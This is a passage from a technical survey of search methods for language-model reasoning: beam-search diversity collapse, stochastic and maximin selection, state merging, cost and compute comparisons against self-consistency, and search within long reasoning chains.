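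Edward Beeching, Lewis Tunstall and Sasha Rush report in Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute* (2024) that, in searches guided by a process reward model, a single step with a high score could make the whole tree collapse onto it. Token-level beam search has the same problem. According to *Diverse Beam Search* (2016), most of the completions it produces stem from one highly rated beam and differ only slightly. Rohatgi and colleagues construct an example in which beam search has rejected every text that begins with 0 by the halfway point.

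Even with random scores, a beam would eventually descend from a single first step, because a first step that drops out never returns. Suppose a beam of *b* = 4 starts with four different first steps. In each round, every parent produces *k* = 4 candidates, and the program keeps 4 of the 16 at random. The probability that any two survivors share a parent is (*k* − 1)/(*bk* − 1), or 20%. The chance that all four survivors descend from one first step is 54% after six rounds and 81% after ten.

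A wider beam slows the loss of diversity but may not add much variety. *Massive-scale Decoding for Text Generation using Lattices* (2021) tested token-level beam widths from 16 to 128 and found that the number of new word pairs in the output grew little.

### What near-copies cost

The search should concentrate on A if A really is the better opening, but doing so hurts when A is wrong. Suppose a first step is right 60% of the time, each continuation of a right first step reaches the answer half the time, and no continuation can repair a wrong one. Four states with separate first steps include at least one success 76% of the time. Four states that share a first step do so 56% of the time, about as often as 2.3 separate attempts would. Adding more descendants of the same step cannot raise this above 60%.

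The evaluator also makes the same mistakes on near-copies. If it has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting an argument, it rejects four rewordings of that argument together 30% of the time, whereas independent errors would almost never remove all four. Similarly, if it overrates a wrong step, it will probably overrate rewordings of that step, which can then fill the beam.

### Choosing the survivors partly at random

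Xie and colleagues preserve some variety by drawing the beam at random instead of always keeping the top *b* states. The program draws *b* different states from the pool, with probabilities that depend on their scores:

P(*s*) ∝ exp(score(*s*)/τ).

The temperature τ here applies to the choice of states and is separate from the temperature for sampling tokens. As τ approaches 0, the method becomes ordinary beam search. For three candidates that score 0.80, 0.78 and 0.40, the chances of being drawn first are:

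| τ | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.40 | Chance that a beam of 2 includes the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 45% | 1% | 3% |
| 1 | 38% | 37% | 25% | 55% |

After each round, the program multiplies τ by a number α between 0 and 1. Xie and colleagues used 0.5. With the same three scores and τ starting at 1, the third candidate's chance of being drawn first would be 25% in the first round, 19% in the second, 10% in the third and 2% in the fourth. The search explores more in early rounds and favors higher scores more strongly in later ones, so random choices do less harm over a long chain.

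Shrinking τ also helps keep selection from drifting towards pure chance as chains grow. A chain's score is a product of numbers below 1, so all scores get smaller as steps are added. At τ = 0.1, a state with a score of 0.80 is chosen over one with 0.40 in 98% of draws between the two. Several rounds later, the scores might be 0.08 and 0.04. The first is still twice as high, but at the same τ it would be chosen in only 60% of draws.

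In their experiments, more randomness generally lowered accuracy when the search returned a single chain, but it significantly helped a majority vote over several chains. Every unlucky draw makes a single chain worse, but a vote can still be correct when some chains are bad, and it benefits when the others reach the answer by different routes. In tests by Yu and colleagues, who used a trained value model, random selection also kept viable states in the beam more often.

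Random selection ignores what the states contain. At τ = 1, the candidate scoring 0.40 often survives, whether it is a promising alternative or a mistake, and the two leading candidates can still be copies of each other.

### Keeping branches apart

Beeching, Tunstall and Rush developed diverse verifier tree search in response to the collapse they had seen. It splits the search into *b* separate subtrees. In each round, the model proposes *k* steps in every subtree, and the program keeps the best one in each. A plain beam search with the same *b* and *k* compares as many candidates but keeps the best *b* overall, so a strong branch can take places from a weak one.

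They tested both methods on competition mathematics problems, with Llama 3.2 1B as the proposer and a process reward model as the scorer. Plain beam search did better with small budgets, while the separate subtrees did better with large ones, mainly on easy and medium problems. Plain beam search with a large budget did worse than a majority vote on the easiest problems.

This pattern makes sense because each subtree is a beam of 1. If a subtree stays viable with probability 0.9 in each round, it survives ten rounds 35% of the time. With four independent subtrees, at least one survives 82% of the time, and with 16, 99.9%. In a small search, a dead subtree takes up a large share of the places that better branches could use. The calculation is optimistic, though, because the subtrees may start with the same step, and the scorer may make the same error in several of them.

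A gentler method lets branches compete but penalizes candidates that share a parent. *A Simple, Fast Diverse Decoding Algorithm for Neural Generation* (2016) did this for tokens. In the word problem above, a program might subtract 0.05 from a candidate's score for each sibling that outscores it. A2 would fall to 0.76, and B1 would take its place with 0.77.

### Removing repeated states

Two partial solutions are interchangeable if the model gives every possible continuation the same probability after either of them. *Massive-scale Decoding for Text Generation using Lattices* uses this as its strictest definition of equivalence. Merging two solutions that meet this definition loses no information, but real programs can only approximate it.

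Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Get Lost in the Trees*, represent each state as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and merge states whose embeddings are close, so "3 + 4 = 7" and "4 + 3 = 7" should end up in one group. The standard embedding model they started with was often insensitive to numbers, a serious flaw in mathematics, so they trained it further. Some of the training examples came from a test close to the definition above, which checks how much the probabilities of sampled continuations change when one state replaces the other.

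With a separately trained scorer, merging had these effects on beam search:

| Problems | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.8% | 83.2% | 1,550 | 1,170 |
| GSM-Plus, a varied version of GSM8K | 66.9% | 67.4% | 1,880 | 1,610 |
| MATH500 | 37.8% | 38.4% | 6,500 | 6,360 |

The accuracy gains are too small to distinguish from chance, and the token savings nearly disappear on the hardest set. In Monte Carlo tree search, merging cut the tokens used on GSM8K from 10,700 to 3,030. Beam search probably saves fewer tokens because it fills each freed slot in the beam with another state, while a search without a fixed width can do less work.

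The program also has to decide which states to compare. Liu and colleagues compare only sibling steps and keep one from each group of equivalents. But *ChainPrune* (2026) found that equivalent steps often occur on different paths too, among both preferred and rejected candidates. Comparing the whole pool would catch these. Even then, the distinct states in a beam can all descend from A.

Another approach is to have the language model recognise repeats. In *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (May 2026), Hamm and Ajanovic give the model a new state and a list of the states visited so far, and ask it whether the new one is novel. If the model answers no, the search drops the state. They took the idea from classical planning, where a state is novel if it contains a fact, or a small combination of facts, that no earlier state contained. By that standard, an average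 of 88% of the states in a Game of 24 puzzle could be pruned.

They tested this with Qwen3 14B in a depth-first search. The table shows results for the model's thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. Logistics is a planning task about delivering packages by truck and aeroplane. Token counts are averages per problem.

| Task | Solved without pruning | Tokens | Solved with pruning | Tokens |
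|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 47 of 50 | 330,000 | 42 of 50 | 18,000 |
| Logistics | 47 of 50 | 69,000 | 48 of 50 | 9,000 |
| Hardest MATH problems | 38 of 50 | 9,000 | 42 of 50 | 10,000 |

Pruning saved a lot of compute on the planning tasks, and the drop in solved Blocksworld problems could be due to chance. On MATH, the extra questions used about as much compute as pruning saved. In one Blocksworld setup without thinking mode, pruning more than doubled the compute used, and the success rate stayed very low.

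The model was mostly detecting duplicates. In thinking mode, it made the right decision in all 50 ordinary test cases, most of which were exact repeats. When the state was neither a repeat nor novel by the classical standard, it was right at most once in 50.

A plain beam search would need to compare new states only with the current pool to use this method safely. If it also compares them with states that the evaluator has dropped, it will reject a second copy of a state that the evaluator dropped by mistake, and the evaluator will have no chance to correct the error.

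### Making the proposals differ

Selection can't preserve variety that the proposer never generated, and raising the sampling temperature often adds little. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) uses action templates instead. For each branch, a controller chooses from a fixed set of actions, such as giving an example or addressing a particular subtopic. The program turns the action into opening words, and the model must continue from them. In an argument for banning single-use plastics, one branch might have to start with "For example", which leads the model to describe an existing ban.

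They tested the method on 90 creative writing prompts, with eight responses to each. For this test, the actions specified a personality trait and the age of the audience. A classifier then counted how many meaningfully different responses there were among the eight:

| Method | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of Thoughts | 1.97 | 2.27 | 2.78 |
| Tree of Thoughts, with the actions described in the prompt | 2.38 | 2.76 | 3.29 |
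| Action templates | 4.24 | 4.57 | 4.94 |

Doubling the temperature increased the number of different kinds of response from Tree of Thoughts by less than one. Templates at the lowest temperature produced more variety than either version of Tree of Thoughts at the highest, and a language model also rated the template responses higher in quality.

The trees in this test were only one step deep, so the experiment measures how well the method creates different branches, not whether they survive several rounds of selection. For mathematics, a designer might use actions such as "work backwards" or "try a small case". Bamberger and colleagues did not test such actions, and if a problem has only one practical route, forcing an unsuitable approach could waste candidates.

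### Choosing a beam that can withstand shared errors

The maximin method of Joo and Klabjan changes how the program selects the beam. Ordinary beam search picks the *b* states with the largest total score. Their method subtracts a penalty for similarity and picks the set with the largest value of

Σᵢ *s*ᵢ − *B* √(Σᵢ Σⱼ *K*ᵢⱼ),

where the sums run over the states in the set. Here *s*ᵢ is the score of state *i*, and *K*ᵢⱼ measures the similarity of two states on a scale from 0 to 1. Each state has a similarity of 1 to itself. The square root is *b* if all the states are identical and √*b* if they have nothing in common. The number *B* expresses how wrong the scores might be.

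In the word problem, let A1 and A2 have a similarity of 0.9, let each have a similarity of 0.1 to B1, and let *B* be 0.2:

| Beam | Total score | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | 1.63 | 0.2 × √3.8 = 0.39 | 1.24 |
| A1 and B1 | 1.59 | 0.2 × √2.2 = 0.30 | 1.29 |

The program now keeps B1. If B1 had scored 0.40, the program would have kept the two similar states instead, because with these numbers the penalty can outweigh a score difference of at most about 0.09. The method therefore keeps an alternative only if it scores nearly as well, whereas random selection can keep any state.

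The penalty comes from assuming that similar states have similar scoring errors and that *B* limits how large those errors can be. The second term is then the largest total error that the chosen set could have, so the formula gives the lowest true value the set could have, and the program maximises this minimum. Joo and Klabjan also prove that a beam of similar non-viable states is never the best choice under this rule if a sufficiently different viable state scores only slightly lower.

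Checking every possible set would take too long, so the program builds a set one state at a time and then tries swaps. It estimates *B* separately in each round from how much the scores vary within a chain. At a beam width of 4, the procedure added about 0.3% to the running time. The table shows accuracy on MATH500 with a separately trained process reward model and four candidates per state. Best-of-N sampled as many complete solutions as the search had candidates per round.

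| Proposer | Beam width | Plain beam search | Best-of-N | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 4 | 72.4% | 75.2% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16 | 76.6% | 76.8% | 78.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4 | 63.2% | 63.4% | 63.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 16 | 66.4% | 65.8% | 70.2% |

The gains over plain beam search range from 0.6 to 4.4 points. The paper highlights an average improvement of 17 to 35%, but this figure is relative and depends heavily on two competition sets of 30 problems each, where initial accuracy was low. Still, maximin beat best-of-N in all four rows, while plain beam search did so in only one.

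Two further tests on 100 problems support the explanation that maximin limits the damage from scoring errors and repetition. When Joo and Klabjan added strong noise to the scores, plain beam search lost 12.7% of its accuracy, while maximin lost 1.4%. Maximin's lead over a beam search that ranked states by text probability was largest at the lowest sampling temperature, where candidates are most alike.

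The method needs a measure of similarity, which Joo and Klabjan computed from the internal activations of the process reward model. A self-evaluated search without access to activations would need a separate embedding model. A poor measure can remove the benefit. When Joo and Klabjan used raw distances between activations instead of angles, accuracy fell from 79% to 74%, below the 76% of plain beam search.

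### Measuring diversity and deciding whether to pay for it

The simplest measure of collapse is the number of different first steps among the chains in the current beam. The program can count these from the chains it already stores, but two wordings of the same step count as different. Grouping states by meaning avoids this. Wang and colleagues, who merged states by their embeddings, divide the number of samples by the number of groups. This ratio rises with the number of samples even if the proposer hasn't changed. A model that can produce only three different steps has a ratio of at least 1.7 with five samples and at least 3.3 with ten, so ratios are comparable only between pools of equal size.

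The similarities in the maximin formula can also give an effective number of states, *b*² / Σᵢ Σⱼ *K*ᵢⱼ. For four states, this is 4 if they are unrelated, 1.6 if every pair has similarity 0.5, and about 1.1 if every pair has similarity 0.9. Counting different words or word pairs measures diversity less well, because it treats a paraphrase as new and barely detects a changed minus sign.

More variety does not always help. In token-level tests in *Massive-scale Decoding for Text Generation using Lattices*, a method that forced beams to differ produced more varied text as the beam widened, but its quality fell substantially. On easy tasks, there may also be nothing to gain. When Codex counted objects in a list, it was right 96.7% of the time without search and 96.8% with it. Xie and colleagues suggest that a confident model proposes much the same steps even at a high temperature, so the search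 has few alternatives to choose from.

A pilot run can show whether lost diversity is causing failures. After finding the viable candidates that a failed search dropped, the designer can compare their first steps with those of the survivors. If the first steps differ, separate subtrees or a similarity penalty might have kept a viable candidate in the beam. If they are the same, the evaluator misranked candidates within one branch, and reserving places for other branches would have left even fewer for that branch.

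## What the search costs, and comparisons at equal budget

The model has to write and score every candidate, including those added only for variety. Scoring candidates usually takes far more model calls than writing them.

### Counting the calls

The first round extends one state, and each of the other *T* − 1 rounds extends *b* states. Over the whole search, the number of states extended is

*E* = 1 + (*T* − 1)*b*.

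With *k* candidates per state, the search scores *kE* candidates. If the model evaluates each one *v* times, that takes *vkE* evaluation calls. A proposer that writes lists needs one call per extended state, so the total is *E*(1 + *vk*). For the Game of 24, with *b* = 5, *k* = 8, *T* = 3 and *v* = 3, the counts are:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal calls | 1 | 5 | 5 | 11 |
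| Candidates | 8 | 40 | 40 | 88 |
| Evaluation calls | 24 | 120 | 120 | 264 |

Evaluation accounts for 264 of the 275 calls, or 96%. If the proposer sampled each candidate separately, proposing would take 88 calls, and evaluation would still make up 75% of the total. Writing out the final answer adds a little more.

Each additional round adds 125 calls, so the number of calls grows linearly with depth. Without pruning, the search would score 584 candidates over three rounds and 4,680 over four.

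Voting takes fewer calls because each vote covers the whole pool of candidates. The creative writing search took 20 calls, half of them votes. The voting prompts are longer, though, since each contains all five candidates.

### Tokens, memory and waiting time

Calls differ greatly in length, so their number says little about the price. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, write the price of using a commercial model as

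*c* = α₁*n*ᵢ + α₂*n*ₒ,

where *n*ᵢ is the number of prompt tokens, *n*ₒ is the number of generated tokens, and α₁ and α₂ are the prices per token. In August 2023, OpenAI charged $0.03 per thousand prompt tokens for GPT-4 and $0.06 per thousand generated tokens. When a program requests several replies to one prompt, it pays for the prompt only once, so three verdicts on a state cost less than three separate requests.

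Prompt tokens can grow faster than the number of calls because each prompt repeats all earlier steps. Suppose a problem takes 200 tokens and each step takes 100. Evaluating one path after every step then takes 7,500 prompt tokens over 10 steps and 25,000 over 20. This growth doesn't occur in the Game of 24 because its prompts contain only the remaining numbers.

Prefix caching avoids much of the repeated processing of the same text. A model computes numbers called keys and values for each token and uses them when it processes later tokens. A program can store these numbers and reuse them for any prompt that begins with exactly the same text. In a self-evaluated search, if the evaluation prompt begins with the instructions and worked examples, all the evaluation calls can reuse the keys and values for that text. If the evaluation question instead comes directly after the problem and the steps,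 the evaluator can reuse the keys and values already stored from the proposer's calls.

Sharing a prefix also saves memory. *Merge and Branch* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, gives the formula for token-level beam search. With a shared prefix of *P* tokens and *b* branches of *L* tokens each, the program stores *P* + *bL* tokens instead of *b*(*P* + *L*). For a 1,000-token prefix and five branches of 200 tokens, that is 2,000 tokens instead of 6,000. The speedup depends on the prefix's length. In tests with Qwen2.5-7B, *RKSC* (2026) found no gain at 128 or 256 tokens, 13% at 512 and 45% at 1,024.

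Batching means generating several texts at once. To produce a token, the hardware has to load the model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. If 40 candidates advance together, the hardware can use each load to produce a token for every candidate, whereas revising a single answer 40 times requires a separate load for every token of every revision.

A large cache can cancel this advantage. If the stored keys and values for all the branches don't fit in memory, the program has to split the batch, or delete some keys and values and recompute them later. *ArborKV* (2026) describes this cache as the bottleneck that limits the size of such searches.

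Hooper, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *ETS*, show that the number of model calls can be a poor predictor of running time. Using a 34-billion-parameter model and a separately trained process reward model, they compared plain beam search, a search with separate subtrees, and REBASE, which gives promising states more continuations than weak ones. Each search considered 256 candidates at a time. All three used similar numbers of calls and arithmetic operations, but REBASE took considerably longer because its branches were more varied and therefore shared less text. The diversity that protects a beam from shared errors thus increases memory use. Hooper and colleagues reduced this memory use by dropping redundant branches and keeping those that differed in meaning. Compared with REBASE, this made the cache 1.8 times smaller and raised throughput by a factor of 1.4, with little loss of accuracy.

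Waiting time depends mainly on how much of the work can run in parallel. All the proposals in a round can run together, and so can all the evaluations, but each round can start only after the previous one finishes. If every call took two seconds and the hardware could run any number at once, the three-round search would take about 12 seconds plus the time for the final answer. Self-consistency could run all its chains at the same time.

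### What searches have cost

Yao and colleagues report these averages for one Game of 24 puzzle with GPT-4:

| Method | Generated tokens | Prompt tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 direct answers | 1,800 | 1,000 | $0.13 |
| 100 chains of thought | 6,700 | 2,200 | $0.47 |
| Search with *b* = 5 | 5,500 | 1,400 | $0.74 |

The search generated less text than the 100 chains but cost 57% more. The number of prompt tokens printed for the search is probably a mistake. At OpenAI's prices, 5,500 generated tokens and 1,400 prompt tokens would cost $0.37, while the listed cost of $0.74 implies nearly 14,000 prompt tokens. The costs in the other two rows of the table match OpenAI's prices. If 14,000 is right, processing prompts repeatedly accounted for more than half of the search's cost.

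In the creative writing task, the search cost $0.32 per passage, compared with $0.07 for a chain of thought. Most of the text generated was the passages, and the search wrote five of them.

Wang, Jain and colleagues reran the Game of 24 search on 100 puzzles and paid $159.87, or about $1.60 per puzzle. This is more than twice the cost in the original paper for nominally the same search, so such figures are only a rough guide. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 as the evaluator cut the bill to $33.53, which means GPT-4's evaluations must have made up at least 79% of the $159.87. The top-ranked answer was right for 68% of puzzles, down from 74%, but with 100 puzzles that difference could be chance.

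They also varied the width and the number of verdicts. The calls in this table come from the formula above, with *k* = 8:

| Search with GPT-4 in both roles | Calls | Top answer right |
|---|---|---|
| *b* = 5, three verdicts | 275 | 74% |
| *b* = 5, one verdict | 99 | 73% |
| *b* = 3, three verdicts | 175 | 77% |
| *b* = 1, three verdicts | 75 | 65% |

Using one verdict instead of three lost only one point by this measure, though Wang, Jain and colleagues describe the loss as significant. Across the whole beam, the share of final answers that were right fell from 40% to 35%. When the program chose states at random, none of the top answers were right. The search therefore needed an evaluator, but the second and third verdicts seem to have added little.

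Paying for one longer evaluation, in which the model reasons before judging, may be a better use of money than paying for several short ones. In an appendix, Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 reason step by step before judging complete Game of 24 solutions. Its accuracy rose from 87% to 99%, and the loop in which it checked its own answers solved 32% of the puzzles instead of 3%. The judge generated 17 times as many tokens, but the prompts stayed the same, so the cost of checking only somewhat more than doubled. On graph colouring and Blocksworld, the judge improved much less and the loop did not solve more problems.

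Xie and colleagues spent far more than this in their main experiments. These are the figures for Codex on GSM8K:

| Method | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 300 | 72.0% |
| Self-consistency over many programs | 7,400 | 80.4% |
| Search returning one program | 27,700 | 80.2% |
| Search followed by a vote over many programs | 550,000 | 85.5% |

The search that returned one program used almost four times as many tokens as self-consistency and was no more accurate. Adding a vote made the search five points more accurate than self-consistency, but it used 74 times as many tokens. Much of the token use came from sampling 16 next steps from each state.

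The comparison somewhat overstates the search's relative cost. Xie and colleagues counted only generated tokens for the other methods, but for their own they also counted the extra prompt tokens that self-evaluation required. Processing a prompt token usually costs less than generating a token, so the gap in money would be smaller than the gap in tokens.

### Search against sampling at the same budget

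To compare the methods with similar amounts of computation, Xie and colleagues reduced the samples per state from 16 to 2 and used Llama-2 13B. Both methods ended with a majority vote. The first five sets contain maths problems, which the model solved by writing programs, and the last two contain commonsense questions.

| Problems | Self-consistency | Tokens | Search | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
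| GSM8K | 41.8% | 13,900 | 46.1% | 12,600 |
| AQuA | 30.7% | 6,600 | 31.5% | 6,000 |
| SVAMP | 71.2% | 5,900 | 74.6% | 5,000 |
| ASDiv | 66.2% | 2,700 | 67.7% | 2,500 |
| TabMWP | 43.7% | 1,900 | 49.6% | 1,200 |
| StrategyQA | 71.0% | 2,700 | 70.6% | 2,600 |
| CommonsenseQA | 74.4% | 1,200 | 74.0% | 1,200 |

This comparison is the best evidence here for self-evaluated beam search, because both methods use the same model and a similar budget, and neither has an outside checker. The search scored higher on all five sets of maths problems, and on GSM8K its lead grew with the budget. It gained nothing on commonsense questions, though its losses there are too small to distinguish from chance. Xie and colleagues attribute the lack of gain to shorter chains, which give errors less room to accumulate. The evaluator was also worse at distinguishing right chains from wrong ones on these questions,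 and evaluation used tokens that self-consistency could use for more votes.

Token counts leave out waiting time and memory. The experiment also covers only one model from 2023, which got more than half of the GSM8K problems wrong. A stronger model makes fewer errors for any search to correct.

Stechly and colleagues compared the Game of 24 search with repeated guessing. From the prices in the original paper, they calculated that one search cost as much as about 150 chains of thought. They then gave GPT-4 up to 150 attempts at each puzzle, with a program that accepted only correct answers. GPT-4 solved 70% of the puzzles this way, close to the search's 74%.

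But the 150 attempts were direct answers without a chain of thought, which cost much less. At $0.13 per hundred, they would cost about $0.20, roughly a quarter of the price of a search. The cost comparison therefore favors guessing more than Stechly and colleagues suggest.

Two other differences favour guessing. A program checked the guesses without error, while the search relied on GPT-4's verdicts. The two experiments also seem to have used different versions of GPT-4 or different prompts. GPT-4 solved 42% of the puzzles within 25 direct attempts in Stechly and colleagues' experiment, but only 33% within 100 in Yao and colleagues'. With Yao and colleagues' model and prompts, 150 attempts would probably have solved well under 70% of the puzzles. The comparison supports guessing when a reliable checker is available, but it can't show which method is better without one.

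Wang, Jain and colleagues tested the same puzzle. With GPT-4, the other methods stopped improving early, and the tree search beat them by a wide margin even after accounting for the compute it used. With GPT-3.5, the paper's text reports that self-consistency did considerably better than the search, but its detailed results are less clear. If any correct answer counted, 100 chains solved 46% of the puzzles and the search solved 35%, but if only the top answer counted, the chains solved 4% and the search 25%. So with GPT-3.5, sampling chains beat the search only if something else could recognise a correct answer.

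### Search without separate evaluation calls

Since evaluation takes most of the calls, one way to save money is to leave it out. In *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, Pendurkar and Sharon guide the search by the probabilities that the model assigns to its own steps. They adapt an older algorithm called Levin tree search, which gives each state the cost

cost(*s*) = *g*(*s*) / π(*s*),

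where *g*(*s*) is the number of steps so far and π(*s*) is the product of their probabilities. The program always extends the state with the lowest cost, wherever it is in the tree. Long or improbable paths become expensive, so the search moves to another branch before it has exhausted the first.

Suppose the model gives two openings probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. The search extends the first and gets two continuations, each with a probability of 0.5. Dividing depth by total probability gives 2 / 0.255, or about 7.8, for each continuation and 1 / 0.49, or about 2.0, for the second opening. The second opening has the lower value, so the search extends it next. A depth-first search would instead extend one of the first opening's continuations.

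Pendurkar and Sharon prove that the number of states extended before the search reaches a finished answer is at most the lowest value of *g*/π among the finished answers in the sampled tree. If an answer lies four steps deep and each step has a probability of 0.5, the limit is 64. For long text, the limit is too high to be useful. A solution of ten steps, each 20 tokens long, with a probability of 0.95 per token, gives a limit of about 285,000. The theorem applies to any finished answer, right or wrong, so it doesn't guarantee a correct one.

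In the experiments, the budget was the number of steps generated, with a step counted twice if the model also had to evaluate it. The beam search used a width of 3 and generated up to three candidates per state, all of which the model had to evaluate. The first round therefore used up to 6 units, each later round up to 18, and a four-round search up to 60.

With Llama 3.2 3B, beam search did about as well as Levin tree search on two-step Blocksworld problems. It did worse on four-step problems because extending three states at every level used up the budget. Wider and narrower beams did no better within these budgets.

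On additional models and tasks, Levin tree search did at least as well as depth-first search in every case. Its largest lead was on PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems, where Llama 3.1 8B solved 70.4% with Levin tree search and 49.0% with depth-first search. The temperature in the cost formula can differ from the one used for sampling. The extended abstract of *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* reports that cost-formula temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5 worked best. Very low values made the search commit early, as depth-first search does, and high values made it spread its budget too evenly.

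Counting an evaluation as a full step probably overstates its compute when the evaluator only writes "yes" or "no" and can reuse a cached prompt, but the results were similar when the budget was measured in seconds. A more serious limit is that these experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and very small budgets, and stopped at the first finished answer. A stronger model may evaluate its steps accurately enough to justify the extra calls. With Codex on GSM8K, self-evaluation added three points to a search guided by text probability.

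### Spending more only where it helps

Beam search with a fixed width uses as much computation on easy problems as on hard ones. With search, GPT-4 solved 90 of 100 GSM8K problems instead of 86, and 83 of 100 StrategyQA problems instead of 82. Both gains are small enough to be chance, yet each search took 20 calls. Yao and colleagues recommend search for tasks on which chain-of-thought prompting performs poorly, or for smaller models on easier tasks. They also suggest stopping as soon as the search finds a solution and narrowing the beam when the evaluator rates some of its states impossible.

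Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *LiteSearch*, adjust the number of candidates to each state. Their scorer is a separately trained value network that estimates the chance *V* that a state leads to a right answer. Setting the chance that at least one of *n* independent continuations succeeds, 1 − (1 − *V*)ⁿ, equal to a target ε and solving for *n* gives log(1 − ε) / log(1 − *V*). LiteSearch divides the result by the depth *d*, rounds it up and applies a maximum *B*:

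*k* = min(⌈log(1 − ε) / (*d* log(1 − *V*))⌉, *B*).

With the paper's settings of ε = 0.9 and *B* = 10, the formula allows these numbers of candidates:

| Estimated chance of success | Depth 1 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1 |

The program extends the state with the highest value first and stops when a finished solution scores above 0.8. It therefore spends little on a problem when the first attempts look good. These are the results for Mixtral-8×7B on GSM8K, where a weighted vote counts each solution in proportion to its score from the value network:

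| Method | Accuracy | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One solution | 60.7% | 140 |
| Majority vote over 20 solutions | 76.9% | 2,630 |
| Beam search, *b* = 5, *k* = 5 | 80.1% | 2,220 |
| Weighted vote over 10 solutions | 83.0% | 1,320 |
| LiteSearch with 10 candidates for every state | 80.2% | 1,790 |
| LiteSearch with adaptive numbers | 82.3% | 550 |

LiteSearch was slightly more accurate than beam search and used a quarter of the tokens. The weighted vote was also more accurate than beam search, used 40% fewer tokens and needed no search. The same scorer was thus more useful for weighting complete solutions than for pruning partial ones. In one failure that Wang, Song and colleagues examined, the value network gave the correct solution a high score once it was complete, but had scored its first two steps far below the first step of a wrong solution.

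The LiteSearch paper then combined its search with weighted voting. When the search's answer scored below 0.9, the program discarded it and took a weighted vote over 20 solutions. This reached 84.7% accuracy with 990 tokens, compared with 84.3% and 2,630 tokens for voting on every problem.

These token counts leave out the computation used by the value network. Wang, Song and colleagues justify this by noting that the network outputs only one number, which takes much less computation than generating text. A self-evaluated search has no such lightweight scorer, so its savings would depend on how many evaluation calls the adaptive rule avoids. The search would also need scores that behave like probabilities. If a model gives nearly every state a 0.8, the formula allows two candidates at the first level and one at every later level, even on problems that need more.

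## Beam search with models trained to reason at length

A model trained to reason at length already adjusts how much computation it uses. It tries an idea, checks it, drops it and tries another, all in one continuous text, and stops when it has an answer. Beam search can still extend several such texts in parallel, but it is harder to decide where a step ends, and the model may correct a wrong step a page later.

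### Search inside a single chain

Some developers teach this behaviour by training on text that records a search. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) lists several examples. Stream of Search wrote out depth-first and breadth-first searches as text, Self-Backtracking gave the model an explicit command to backtrack, and ASTRO turned Monte Carlo tree searches into chains of reasoning with reflection and recovery. Others use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems with checkable answers and training makes the successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek-R1 learned search-like reasoning this way.

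A beam search deletes a failed attempt, while a single chain keeps it and continues from there. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, work out when this is better than sampling independent solutions. In their mathematical model, each attempt has up to *T* steps. After a failure, the language model reflects and names one step as wrong. Every time it names step *z* after state *s*, the step's score falls by a fixed amount η:

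ℓ(*z* | *s*) = ℓ₀(*z* | *s*) − η · *c*(*s*, *z*),

where ℓ₀ is the original score and *c*(*s*, *z*) counts how often the reflection has named that step. Probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the score, so each naming divides the step's odds by e^η.

If the reflection finds the earliest wrong step often enough, the number of attempts needed grows polynomially with *T*, whereas it can grow exponentially with independent samples.

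The advantage disappears if the reflection finds errors only in the second half of an attempt. Each reflection then rules out one ending, but the wrong opening that led to it stays as likely as before. If every wrong opening can continue in at least two ways at each step, the chance of a right first step doesn't change during the first 2^(*T*/2) attempts, which is about a million for *T* = 40 steps.

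So a single chain, like a beam search, depends on the model's ability to recognise an early mistake. The single chain has the advantage that the model can look back at the mistake after seeing where it led.

Wolf and colleagues also prove that making a wrong step more likely lowers the chance of success, and conclude that discouraging bad steps is safer than encouraging steps that seem good. But the proof only covers encouraging a wrong step, and discouraging a right step also does harm.

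### Where to cut and when to score

Cotnareanu, Roverato and colleagues (2026) observe in *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense* that reasoning models tend to sketch the whole argument without structure, and that this makes any step-level search "difficult to implement in Thinking models".

A program can still split the chain of thought at blank lines, but many of the resulting pieces are half a calculation or a remark that something looks odd. There are also many pieces. A chain of 12,000 tokens has 240 paragraphs if they average 50 tokens each. If a search keeps a viable state with probability 0.99 in each round, it will still have one after 240 rounds only 9% of the time.

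Another option is to train the model to mark its own steps. *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026) does this with two tags per step, one of which encloses the step's outcome. The method is meant to shorten the text the model has to keep in context, but a search could use the same tags to decide where to split the reasoning and score it.

The harder problem is that the evaluator has to score a chain before the model has had a chance to correct its errors. Suppose the latest paragraph of one chain contains an addition error, but the model usually checks its totals, so 70% of continuations end in the right answer. A second chain has no errors so far, but its approach leads to the right answer only 40% of the time. An evaluator that checks whether the steps so far are correct would keep the second chain and drop the first. To rank them properly, it would have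 to predict how often the model catches its own errors. Exploration causes the same difficulty, since work on a special case can look like a dead end just before it shows how to solve the general one.

Wolf and colleagues measured how often models reached the right answer on AIME 2025 when continuing from successive points in their own reasoning chains. In chains that ended in the right answer, the success rate generally rose. In the others, it stayed low and fluctuated. Passages of self-correction sometimes lowered the rate and sometimes raised it sharply, so a score taken during one may be a poor guide to what follows.

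### Value-guided search over blocks

*Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cuts the text every 4,096 tokens instead of defining a step, and scores each block with a separately trained value model of 1.5 billion parameters.

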